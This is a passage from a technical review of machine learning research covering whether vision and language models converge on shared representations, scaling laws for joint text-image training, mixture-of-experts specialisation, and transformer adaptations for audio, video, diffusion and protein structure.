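The score rose roughly linearly with the language model's skill at predicting text, and better vision models also scored higher. But the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference between the models.

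Training on captions evidently increases a vision model's agreement with language models. CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, scored higher than the other vision models, and its score fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet categories. Captions are not essential, however, because DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) also showed agreement with language models after training on photographs without captions or labels.

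### Why separate models might converge

Huh and colleagues supported their hypothesis with an idealised argument. Suppose that the world is a series of distinct events, and that each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, which no other event produces. Suppose also that each model learns to distinguish observations that occurred close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data and capacity, such a model gives two observations a and b vectors whose dot product is, apart from a constant,

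log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If two events coincide four times as often as chance would predict, the dot product is log 4, or about 1.39. Pictures of those events coincide exactly as often as sentences about them, so the image model and the text model end up with the same table of dot products. The argument does not involve attention and would apply to any sufficiently flexible network.

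The argument is weakest in assuming that each sentence matches one picture. "A dog on a beach" fits millions of photographs, and "I believe in the freedom of speech", a counterexample that Huh and colleagues discuss, is hard to photograph. They suggest that the amount of information language and vision share limits how far their agreement can rise.

Balestriero and LeCun prove a related theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). If two modalities depict one world, and the matched examples used to train each model relate the same states of that world, then the separately trained models differ only by a rotation of their vectors. Language models that predict the next word do not meet these conditions well. Balestriero and LeCun's own text encoder, with 109 million weights, agreed with vision models better than language models with 70 billion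 weights did, so the training objective can matter more than size.

### Broad categories and fine detail

Later researchers have disputed what the similarity scores mean. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons bigger models can seem more alike than they are. Longer vectors raise some similarity measures even when the data are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which makes a high score by chance more likely for deeper models.

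To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, repeating the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only the part of the real score above a threshold that at most about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. After the correction, the correlation between language-model ability and linear CKA, a standard measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities among all items, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better models seem to agree more about which items are close together, but not about how far apart they are.

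A more serious objection is that the pool of images was small. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, and it will be the nearest in both models because the pool contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million while still counting ten neighbours. The score for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large pools, so the increase in size had not made the task impossible.

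A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times what chance would give in a pool of that size, so the two models clearly have something in common. But they agree mostly on broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the pool, the score stayed stable as the pool grew. Among thousands of cars, a vision model may match those photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches captions that name the same make.

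Longer captions closed only part of the gap. On ImageNet photographs, agreement stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Agreement on the ranking of all distances between pictures was then 51–58% of the level that two vision models reach with each other. However, the results do not divide perfectly into coarse agreement and fine disagreement. Relative agreement was 77–85% within single ImageNet categories and similar for category averages, at 0.79 against at least 0.94 for two vision models.

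Researchers also disagree about whether the agreement is still growing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia captions and found that recent models no longer followed the trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Predicting the same average score for all the newer models would have been more accurate than extending the earlier trend.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with DINOv3 and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. It was 0.66 with careful human-written descriptions, and 0.59 after a language model shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement with DINOv3 did not correlate significantly with results on a mathematics test,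 where knowing what things look like is of little use.

With good captions, the neighbour score between separately trained models exceeded 0.3. This was higher than the score between CLIP's image and text halves, which were trained together, but lower than that of a newer joint system. Models of the same modality scored about 0.5 with each other. However, Herbst and colleagues used pools of 1,024 pairs, so the objection about fine detail still applies despite their higher scores.

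Other methods have given results more favourable to shared representation. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) allowed several captions per image and several images per caption, and concluded that vision and language models share even subtle distinctions that people make. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) examined the directions between items' vectors and found common structure even where the items' positions differed. The term "shared representation" evidently covers several properties, only some of which vision and language models have.

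### Labels as a route for language

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tried to control one model with directions taken from another, because similar vectors can have different effects in two networks. For each word in a language model, they calculated the direction in which changing an internal vector most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each category in Vision Transformers trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Using nearly 600 category names, they fitted a rotation from one set of directions to the other, then tested it on 120 further categories.

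Adding a rotated language-model direction to every patch of a photograph raised the odds of the intended category about 20-fold relative to the others. Shuffling the names used to fit the rotation almost eliminated the effect. Transfer worked both ways for all 437 pairings of 19 Vision Transformers and 23 language models, but only partially. On a logarithmic scale, the language model's direction had 23% of the effect of the Vision Transformer's own, and the Vision Transformer's direction had 20% of the effect of the language model's own. About two thirds of the effect also went to closely related categories, which fits the finding that agreement is strongest at a coarse level.

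Language influenced what these Vision Transformers learned even though, as Murphy and Brostow stress, the models were never given text. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so people had sorted the photographs by the meanings of nouns before training began. The classifier could therefore learn a boundary that English speakers had drawn, such as the one around "elephant", without being given the word.

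The experiment failed with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels. When the researchers added simple classifiers to these models, they found less agreement with language models than in a baseline with randomised blocks. This also suggests that labels are important for this kind of control. Labels do not explain why DINOv2 and language models agree on neighbours. The best available explanation for that agreement is common structure in the world, at least for broad categories.

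### Convolutional networks

Most of these comparisons were between transformers, so it is hard to rule out the shared architecture as a cause of any similarity. The retest in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), for example, paired 12 language models with 17 Vision Transformers. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models of various designs and found that the more capable ones were more alike, but that comparison included no language models.

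Murphy and Brostow ran a more direct test using video. One of their models, R(2+1)D-18, is an 18-layer, purely convolutional network that had learned to recognise 400 human actions, such as playing the guitar, from video clips and numbered labels. Its internal directions agreed with those of five families of video transformer at least as well as the transformers' directions agreed with one another. After fitting a rotation on 318 actions, they used the convolutional network's directions for 80 other actions to steer the transformers. In four of the five families, the intended action became the top prediction in 57–98% of clips.

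The convolutional network's arrangement of 40 actions was also more similar to those of five text-only language models than it would be if the action names were shuffled. A vision model therefore does not need attention to agree with language models in this way. However, this evidence comes from only one fairly small network, and that network was trained on named categories of action, so the labels may have caused the agreement.

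### Positive and negative signs in text, images and sound

A study from June 2026 looked for a common way of storing concepts. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, ignored the size of each entry in a model's internal vectors and kept only its sign. For a given concept, let p be the share of its examples in which a particular entry is positive, and q the share among other examples. The entry's score is

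(1 + |p − q|) / 2

An entry that is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other words scores 0.8. Entries that score at least 0.75 make up the concept's pattern, and the researchers classify a new example by how much of the pattern it matches. They measure success by AUC, the probability that a random member of the concept matches more of the pattern than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

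In the internal layers of four language models, the average AUC was above 0.998 for up to 175 concepts, including animals, emotions and professions. The researchers applied the same procedure to three other transformers. In DINOv2, it detected 9 of 12 broad ImageNet categories, with an AUC of 0.831. In a Vision Transformer trained with ImageNet labels, it detected 11 of the 12, with an AUC of 0.977. In AST, an audio transformer, all 50 types of sound had an AUC above 0.70, and 47 were above 0.80.

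These patterns depend on training, since the method detected at most 11 of the 175 concepts in language models with random weights. Related tests also worked in Mamba and RWKV, two language models without standard self-attention, so the use of signs is not limited to transformers. The result for DINOv2 shows that labels are not necessary, but they probably make the patterns clearer.

The codes are similar only in form. The procedure finds a separate set of patterns in each model, and the signs that mark dogs in DINOv2 need not correspond to those that mark the word "dog" in a language model. The result is therefore much weaker evidence of common knowledge than shared neighbours or successful steering. Any network that separates categories well is likely to have some entries whose signs differ between categories, even if it has nothing in common with a network trained on other data.

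## Training one model on text and images from the start

Most of the models compared in the previous section learned from only one kind of data. Researchers build joint models of text and images in two main ways. The usual way is to attach a vision encoder to a trained language model through a small connecting network, then train the language model further so it can use the image tokens. The other is to train a single transformer on text and images together, starting from random weights.

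Attaching an image encoder to a trained language model saves computing because it reuses parts that already work. It is weaker evidence about generality because the language model has learned a great deal from text before it receives any images, so it is hard to tell which abilities came from text and which from images. Training one model on both from scratch tests more directly whether text and images can share weights, and how training on one affects performance on the other.

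### Chameleon and Transfusion

A language model predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary, but images have no vocabulary. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, uses a separate network to compress each small area of an image and replace it with the closest entry in a fixed list of codes, which serves as the vocabulary. The transformer then predicts words and image codes in the same way. This makes the design uniform, but converting images to codes loses detail.

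Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, kept image patches as lists of numbers and gave them their own training objective, called diffusion. Training adds random noise to an image's vectors, and the transformer learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Words keep the usual objective of predicting the next token, and training reduces the sum

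L = L(text) + λ L(image)

where L(text) is the error in predicting words, L(image) is the squared error in predicting noise, and λ sets the balance between them. Attention also differs by modality. A word can draw only on earlier tokens, while the patches of an image can all draw on one another.

The researchers trained Chameleon-style models on the same data for comparison. Transfusion matched the quality of those models' images with less than a third of the computing, and the quality of their captions with 22% of it. It also needed 50–60% as much computing to predict text equally well, which is surprising because both methods treat text the same way. Part of the difference may come from changes Chameleon makes to keep training stable, such as extra normalisation in the transformer and a lower learning rate.

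The largest Transfusion model had 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion text tokens and about five passes through 692 million captioned images. It did about as well on text as Llama 1, a language model of similar size, and better than the image generators DALL-E 2 and SDXL on a test of whether pictures match their prompts. But it was not a pure transformer, because a separately trained convolutional network compressed the images, and further convolutional layers, with 0.27 billion weights, connected them to the transformer.

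### Early and late fusion

Late-fusion models pass images through a separate encoder before combining them with text. Early-fusion models use one linear layer to turn image patches into tokens, which the main transformer processes along with the text. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion active weights. Every part of each model, including any encoder, started from random weights, so late fusion did not have its usual advantage of an already trained encoder. All the models took in text and images but produced only text.

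The group summarised the results with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a given C, the error is lowest when N is proportional to C^a and D is proportional to C^b, where a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β). The early-fusion models had α = 0.301 and β = 0.335, so a is about 0.53 and b about 0.47. With 100 times as much computing, the best model would be about 11 times as large and trained on about 9 times as many tokens. These exponents are close to those for language models trained on text alone.

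As computing power increased, early and late fusion improved at almost the same rate. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory. A separate encoder therefore seems to have no inherent advantage when the whole model is trained from scratch. This comparison does not measure how much a developer saves by starting with an encoder already trained on billions of images.

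### Text ability with and without visual data

A common worry about joint training is that images take up capacity the model needs for language. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that generate both text and images. By default, they trained only the main transformer from scratch. Its images first passed through SigLIP 2, a frozen vision encoder already trained on captioned pictures, so language had influenced the image vectors before joint training began.

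Their objective for images is flow matching, a relative of diffusion. For an image vector z and random noise ε, the transformer receives

(1 − t)ε + tz

with t drawn at random between 0 and 1, and learns to predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. If one entry of z is 0.8, the noise is −0.2 and t is 0.25, the transformer receives 0.05 and should predict 1.

The researchers measured text ability by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average prediction error. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. They trained one model on 520 billion text tokens, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions left perplexity on held-out web text unchanged or slightly better. Adding captioned pictures made it worse, and adding a mixture of video,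 captioned pictures and recordings of actions made it only slightly worse.

Tong and colleagues therefore blame the captions, whose language differs from that of ordinary web pages. Among three sources of captions, the two least like the web text raised perplexity more than the third. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, models trained on the mixtures all did slightly worse than the model trained on text alone. The joint models also had twice as much training in total, so the experiment shows that visual data does little harm to language when a developer adds it to the text rather than replacing text with it.

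The evidence that text helped with images was clearer. With a fixed amount of image data, adding text improved the pictures the model generated, probably in part because the model had to follow written prompts. In another test, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of ordinary text answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. This looks like cross-modal transfer, though answering questions also takes skill with language, which the extra text may have improved.

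They also compared joint training with adding vision later. After fine-tuning on the same questions, models first trained on text and visual data together beat models first trained only on text, for every type of image input tested. Again, the joint models had received about twice as many tokens.

### Separate feed-forward networks for text and images

Tong and colleagues also tried giving text and images separate feed-forward networks, instead of the one that all tokens normally share, while keeping self-attention shared. Perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and the score on a test of how closely generated pictures follow descriptions rose from 0.45 to 0.47. The amount of arithmetic stayed the same because each token still passed through only one feed-forward network.

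The version with a shared network has 1.5 billion weights, while the version with separate networks has 2.3 billion, of which each token uses 1.5 billion. The improvement could come from keeping the modalities apart, from having more weights, or from both. An experiment that split the text arbitrarily between two networks would help separate these explanations.

The separate version became the default in most of the paper's other experiments, and it shares less than the term "joint model" suggests. The difference between 2.3 and 1.5 billion means that 0.8 billion of the weights that process each token, more than half, are used only for that token's modality. Much of the remainder is in the tables that convert words to vectors and back, which images do not use. The dimensions the paper gives for a 1.5-billion-weight transformer imply that its 16 attention layers contain only about 0.17 billion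 weights. The finding that text and images coexist with little interference is therefore mostly about shared attention, since separate networks do much of the other processing.

### Mixture of experts and the split by modality

In a mixture of experts, which the Kaiser model of 2017 also used, training determines how the weights are divided. For each token, a small learned network called the router scores the parallel feed-forward networks, or experts, and the token passes through only the highest-scoring ones. Adding experts can therefore increase the total number of weights without much increasing the arithmetic per token.

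In the main mixture-of-experts model that Tong and colleagues tested, each token used 16 of 256 experts. The model had a perplexity of 12.49, compared with 15.06 for a model with the same vision encoder and one feed-forward network per modality. It scored 0.63 for generated pictures, compared with 0.57 for the other model. Both models used about 1.5 billion weights per token, but the mixture of experts had 13.5 billion in total and the other model had 2.3 billion.

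Their scaling experiments suggest that most of the improvement in text has nothing to do with images. After 10²¹ operations of training, these were the perplexities on web text:

| Training data | Without mixture of experts | With mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Text and images | 13.3 | 12.3 |

The text-only model improved by 1.6 and the joint model by 1.0. If experts helped mainly by stopping images from interfering with text, the joint model should have improved more than the text-only model.

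The experts did divide by modality, though. To measure this, the researchers calculated how often the router selected each expert for text tokens, R(text), and for image tokens, R(image), adjusting for the number of tokens of each kind. An expert's score was

S = (R(text) − R(image)) / (R(text) + R(image))

They classified an expert as a text expert if S was above 0.5, meaning the router selected it more than three times as often for text as for images. It was a vision expert if S was below −0.5, and multimodal if S was in between. An expert with rates of 0.8% for text and 0.2% for images scores 0.6, so it is a text expert.

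Most experts came to specialize in text, even though training penalized uneven use of experts. Text experts dominated the early layers, while later layers had more vision and multimodal experts. The researchers did not program the router to separate the modalities, although they reserved one expert for each. The model used the same vision experts to describe and generate pictures, and the two patterns of use had a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer compared.

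Shukor and colleagues had found a similar division in models that produce only text, strongest in the first and last layers. They also found that a learned router consistently gave lower error than a fixed rule that assigned experts by modality. Sharing some experts between text and images therefore seems useful even when the two could be kept separate.

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models on text, images and sound, found no such division. It compared how the routers assigned the modalities to experts, using a measure that is 0 when two modalities use the experts in identical proportions and 1 when they share none. Between text and images, the measure was at most 0.026, and in the largest model it was 0.003–0.004. All the modalities used all the experts about equally.

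Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that their penalty for using experts unevenly may be partly responsible, but Tong and colleagues used such a penalty too. Another possible reason is that Khandelwal's models received images as codes from a list, as Chameleon does, while Tong's received vectors from SigLIP 2 with noise added. A router might distinguish those vectors from words more easily. Khandelwal's models also had only 16 large experts. Whatever the cause, a model trained on both text and images does not have to develop separate weights for each.

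### The 14-fold and 51-fold estimates of data demand

Text and images may also differ in how much data they need as models grow. To find out, Tong and colleagues fixed a computing budget and trained models of several sizes, giving smaller models more tokens so that each used the whole budget. They plotted error against the logarithm of model size, fitted a parabola and took the size at its lowest point as the best for that budget. They repeated this for several budgets to estimate the exponents a and b, separately for text and images.

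For language, a was about 0.47 and b about 0.53, so size and data should grow at similar rates. For vision, they were 0.37 and 0.63, so most additional computing should go into more data. Since N is proportional to C^a and D to C^b, the best amount of data for a model of size N is proportional to N^(b/a):

- language: 0.53/0.47 = 1.13
- vision: 0.63/0.37 = 1.70

The ratio of visual data to text should therefore grow as N^(1.70 − 1.13), or N^0.57. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion weights multiplies the ratio by 100^0.57, or about 14, and going from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies it by 1,000^0.57, or about 51. Both multipliers are relative to the ratio at 1 billion weights, so a trillion-weight model does not necessarily need 51 times as much visual data as text. A model 100 times larger would need about 180 times as much text and 2,500 times as much visual data.

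A developer who trains one model on both would then have to give it too little visual data or more text than is efficient. The conflict was smaller with a mixture of experts. Counting only the weights that each token uses, the exponents were 0.41 and 0.59 for language and 0.36 and 0.64 for vision. By the same calculation, the demand for visual data relative to text would grow about 5-fold and 10-fold instead of 14-fold and 51-fold.

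These projections are very sensitive to small errors in the exponents. If the vision exponents without experts were 0.38 and 0.62, the 51-fold increase would be about 32-fold, and with 0.36 and 0.64 it would be about 89-fold. The general direction is more credible than the exact numbers. If that direction is right, repeating images would not fill the gap, because Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that even unlimited repetition of image data is worth only about one additional pass through new images.

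### A joint model without a vision encoder

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the vision encoder in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. A single layer turns patches of 32 by 32 pixels into tokens, and a mixture-of-experts transformer processes them together with the text. The group, from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained models that use between 71 million and 3 billion weights per token. They trained each one on 250 billion text tokens and 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens, drawn from captioned images and documents that mix images with text.

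The paper estimated how much more computing a joint model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model. For each mixture, it fitted a curve relating text error to the computing spent on text tokens, then used the curve to find the amount needed to match the text-only model's error. The table gives the results as multiples of the text-only budget.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Computing on text | Computing on multimodal data | Total |
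|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.095 | 1.047 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 0.183 | 1.098 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 0.270 | 1.169 |

Matching the text-only model took 4.7%, 9.8% or 16.9% more computing in total, less than the additional 10%, 20% or 30% that the multimodal tokens would require if the amount of text stayed the same. With the largest share of multimodal data, the model needed about 10% less computing on ordinary text. Images may have taught it something useful for language, but the multimodal data also contained captions and documents, so some of the saving may come from the words in them.

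This is compatible with the small effect on perplexity that Tong and colleagues found. They kept the amount of text fixed and let total computing rise, while Wu and colleagues counted the additional computing as a disadvantage. The percentages depend on the fitted curves and on choosing the best model size for each budget, so a developer with a model of fixed size might not achieve them.

At the end of training, the largest text-only model averaged 44.8% on 16 text benchmarks, and the model with the most multimodal data averaged 46.0%. The paper's main example of transfer is reasoning about space in written problems, such as finding a route through a maze described in words. On SpatialEval, the joint model scored 41.4% and the text-only model 36.0%. But the text-only model had scored 40.3% after 225 billion tokens, so its final score may have been unusually low. The group also reports that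 the advantage on these problems grew with model size, which is better evidence than a single pair of scores.

### Why the scaling exponents differ

Wu and colleagues seem to contradict Tong and colleagues about images, because Wu's exponents for multimodal data favour larger models over more data. The table lists the exponents for model size and data from four studies.

| Study | Text | Error measured on image data | Image data |
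|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | 0.525 / 0.477 | Predicting words | 0.520 / 0.479 |
| Tong and colleagues, without experts | 0.47 / 0.53 | Predicting image vectors | 0.37 / 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, with experts | 0.41 / 0.59 | Predicting image vectors | 0.36 / 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.65 / 0.35 | Predicting words | 0.686 / 0.314 to 0.622 / 0.378 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 / 0.50 | Predicting image codes and words | 0.50 / 0.50 |

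The results on images differ mainly because the two errors measure different abilities. Tong's vision error measures how well a model predicts the image itself, while Wu's multimodal error counts only the words in captions and documents, so it measures how well the model predicts language with the help of pictures. It makes sense that this behaves more like language. As the share of multimodal data rose, Wu's exponents moved slightly towards more data, from 0.314 to 0.378.

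This does not explain why the two groups also disagree about plain text. Wu and colleagues measured error during training, whereas Tong and colleagues measured it on held-out text. The groups also used different learning-rate schedules, and Wu's group left the tables that convert words to vectors out of its weight counts. These tables make up a larger share of small models, so omitting them lowers the weight counts of small models proportionally more, and the best model size then appears to grow faster with computing power.

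Another pair of results suggests that exponents can differ greatly even when the kind of error is the same and the designs are similar. The mixture-of-experts models of Shukor and colleagues also produced only text, but their average exponents were 0.36 and 0.66, almost the reverse of Wu's. Khandelwal's equal exponents for images are also uncertain, because a fit in the paper's appendix gives about 0.47 and 0.53. It is therefore too early to say that images in general need more data than text as models grow. The claim is best supported for models that learn to generate image vectors.

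### Interference between modalities

Khandelwal and colleagues tried to measure how much each modality interferes with the others. They replaced the N and D in the scaling law with effective amounts. If a modality makes up a share h of the training tokens, the effective size of the model for that modality is

N × exp(c(1 − h))

where a negative c means that the other modalities take up capacity. The fitted value of c was −0.46 for text and −0.85 for images. A model in which text is 10% of the data therefore predicts text about as well as a model with 66% as many weights. For images the corresponding figure is 47%.

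A similar term adjusts the amount of data. In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images make the text worth about 50 billion fewer tokens. The evidence for this term is weaker, because removing it hardly changed the fit's average accuracy, whereas removing the adjustment for capacity increased the typical error by 38%.

The effect of text on images also depended on the task. When the researchers fitted the two tasks separately, text helped models describe images but made them worse at generating image codes. Tong and colleagues, however, had found that adding text improved image generation. Both results may be right for their own designs, because the two groups represented images differently and Tong's models had separate feed-forward networks by default. Interference seems to depend at least as much on these design choices as on any basic incompatibility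 between text and images.

### One tower or two with little data

All these joint models learned from billions of tokens. With much less data, separate networks can be better. *ESsEN* (Fields and Kennington, 2026) compared small models that match images with text. A one-tower model processes both in a single transformer. A two-tower model encodes text and images separately, then uses layers in which each modality attends to the other. Fields and Kennington pretrained the models on about 6 million image-text pairs, with only 180,000 different images.

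| Weights (millions) | Design | Does a sentence fit an image? (%) | True or false for two images? (%) | Finding the object described (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.7 | One tower | 69.9 | 54.5 | 53.6 | 59.3 |
| 33.7 | Two towers | 74.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 70.9 |
| 54.3 | One tower | 71.0 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| 54.3 | Two towers | 75.0 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 71.1 |

The two-tower models did better in every comparison, and on the true-or-false task the smaller one-tower model was little better than guessing. But the comparison favours two towers, because their encoders had already been trained on text and images separately, while the larger one-tower model started from random weights. Fields and Kennington cite earlier work in which this made little difference, but it might matter a good deal with so few images. In Shukor and colleagues' experiments, both designs started from scratch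 and had far more data, and early fusion was slightly better at small sizes.

The image encoder did not need to be a transformer either. In later tests, a model with a convolutional image encoder and 32.8 million weights averaged 71.5%, while the best model with a Vision Transformer had 46.7 million weights and scored 71.8%. When data is scarce, built-in assumptions and separately trained parts are still useful, as they were for the original Vision Transformer.

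### One architecture with specialised weights

If a joint model uses some weights mainly for text and others mainly for images, it is less clear in what sense the model is general. Its architecture can still be called general, because a mixture-of-experts transformer has the same design for every token and engineers do not have to decide in advance which experts will process images. Learned routers also get better results than fixed rules, which strengthens the case for generality because it suggests that a general method can find a better division of labour than one that people would design.

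The specialisation does weaken the stronger claim that text and images need the same processing. If they did, there would be little reason for the experts in Tong's and Shukor's models to divide by modality. Separate feed-forward networks might also help less, though their additional weights make that harder to judge. Khandelwal's models show that text and images can share all the experts, but the estimates from those models suggest that sharing reduces capacity.

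So far, the most uniform designs have also involved compromises. Wu and colleagues built models without a vision encoder, but these models cannot generate images. Tong and colleagues fed raw pixels to a model that can generate images. Its text perplexity was as good as with any encoder, but its images were worse than with SigLIP 2. Chameleon treats words and image codes identically inside the transformer, but another network must first turn the image into codes.

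## Transformers in use across modalities, and what each use had to change

Engineers now apply the transformer to sound, video, molecules and robots as well as to text and pictures. The seven systems compared in the table below show which parts of the design engineers could keep and which they had to add or replace. Whisper is OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser, and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2021, identifies sounds such as barking. Qwen3.5 is a family of open multimodal models that Alibaba released in 2026. DiT, the diffusion transformer, generates images. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predict the shapes of proteins and other molecules. RT-2, Google DeepMind's 2023 model, controls a robot arm.

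| System | What becomes a token | How position is encoded | Training objective | Parts specific to the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 20 milliseconds of sound | Sines and cosines of time | Predict the next piece of the transcript | Spectrogram, two convolutional layers |
| AST | A square patch of a spectrogram | Learned vectors | Choose the correct labels | Spectrogram, overlapping patches |
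| Qwen3.5, for video | A small area of a sampled frame | Rotations for time, row and column | Predict the next token | Vision encoder, choice of frames |
| DiT | A patch of a compressed image | Sines and cosines of row and column | Predict the noise added to the image | Convolutional compressor, normalisation that depends on the noise level |
| AlphaFold 2 | An amino acid in each of many related proteins, with a further vector for every pair | Distance along the chain | Place the atoms correctly and fill in hidden amino acids | Aligned sequences, triangle updates, attention in 3D space |
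| AlphaFold 3 | An amino acid, a nucleotide or a single atom, with a further vector for every pair | Distance along the chain | Recover atom positions from noisy ones | Pair vectors, triangle updates |
| RT-2 | A piece of a word, an image patch or a rounded arm movement | Order in the sequence, and place in the grid for patches | Predict the next token | Conversion of movements to tokens, robot demonstrations |

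Whisper, AST, DiT and RT-2 keep the standard transformer block almost intact. Qwen3.5 replaces most of its attention layers, and AlphaFold adds operations that language models do not have. Every system also needs its own way of turning data into tokens.

Outputs are often harder to standardise than inputs. *Vision Generalist Model* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that handle many visual tasks, credits the transformer with letting researchers treat different inputs as one series of tokens. But the survey found no standard way to produce all the outputs these tasks require, such as a category, a set of boxes or a label for every pixel.

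### Sound and video

Whisper and AST both start with a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. A fixed formula computes it on a frequency scale based on human hearing. AST cuts the grid into patches and processes them like a photograph. Gong and colleagues started from the weights of a Vision Transformer trained on photographs, which improved accuracy. But moving a pattern sideways in a spectrogram changes when a sound occurs, while moving it up changes its pitch, and the network has to learn this difference from examples.

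Whisper divides audio only along time. It represents 30 seconds of sound as a spectrogram with 3,000 narrow columns, which two small convolutional layers reduce to 1,500 tokens. An ordinary transformer then converts these tokens into a transcript.

Video is difficult mainly because it produces so many tokens. One minute at two frames per second, with 196 patches per frame, gives 23,520 tokens, so a single attention head would compute about 553 million scores. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which adapts Qwen3.5 for search, the model samples frames, uses a vision encoder to compress each into a shorter sequence of tokens, and places those tokens among the words.

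Qwen3.5 marks position with rotary encoding, now common in language models. This method rotates a query at position m by an angle mθ and a key at position n by nθ, so their dot product depends on position only through the difference m − n. For video, the model uses separate rotations for time, row and column, which gives each patch three position coordinates instead of the single one used for a word.

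### Diffusion transformers

Until 2022, most diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, used a convolutional network called a U-Net. The U-Net used some attention, but only in the layers that processed the image at low resolution. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer modelled closely on the Vision Transformer.

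Their system first compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to a grid of 32 by 32 with four numbers at each point, or 4,096 in all. A separately trained convolutional network does this. Training then mixes the compressed image x with random noise ε:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a is close to 1 for slight noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. If one entry of x is 0.5, its noise is −1 and a is 0.64, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. The transformer receives −0.2 and should predict −1. With patches of 2 by 2 grid points it has 256 tokens to process. Once the system has generated a compressed picture from noise, it decompresses the result.

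The transformer also needs the noise level and the category of object to draw as input. The simplest method is to supply both as extra tokens, which requires no change to the block. Peebles and Xie compared this with three alternatives. The best made a small change to the block so that the noise level and category control the normalisation step. A small network uses them to compute how much to scale and shift the entries of every token, and how much each half of the block contributes. The contributions start at zero, so each block at first passes its input through unchanged. This version used slightly less computation than the one with extra tokens, and after 400,000 training steps its FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, was nearly half as high.

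The largest model reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet pictures of this size, better than any earlier diffusion model. Larger transformers and smaller patches both consistently improved the pictures. Peebles and Xie concluded that the U-Net's inductive bias was not crucial. But their system still used convolution to compress and decompress images, and they described it as a hybrid.

Diffusion transformers are now a dominant design for generating images and video, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), which names OpenAI's Sora and Stable Diffusion 3 as examples. Nearly all large models of this kind still work on compressed images. Stable Diffusion 3 also changed the transformer block to handle written prompts. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes how text and image tokens have separate weights and interact only in a joint attention step. This keeps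 the two more separate than only giving each its own feed-forward network, which Tong and colleagues tested.

### AlphaFold 2 and the geometry of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Determining the shape by experiment can take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of the chain's main atoms with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best system's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

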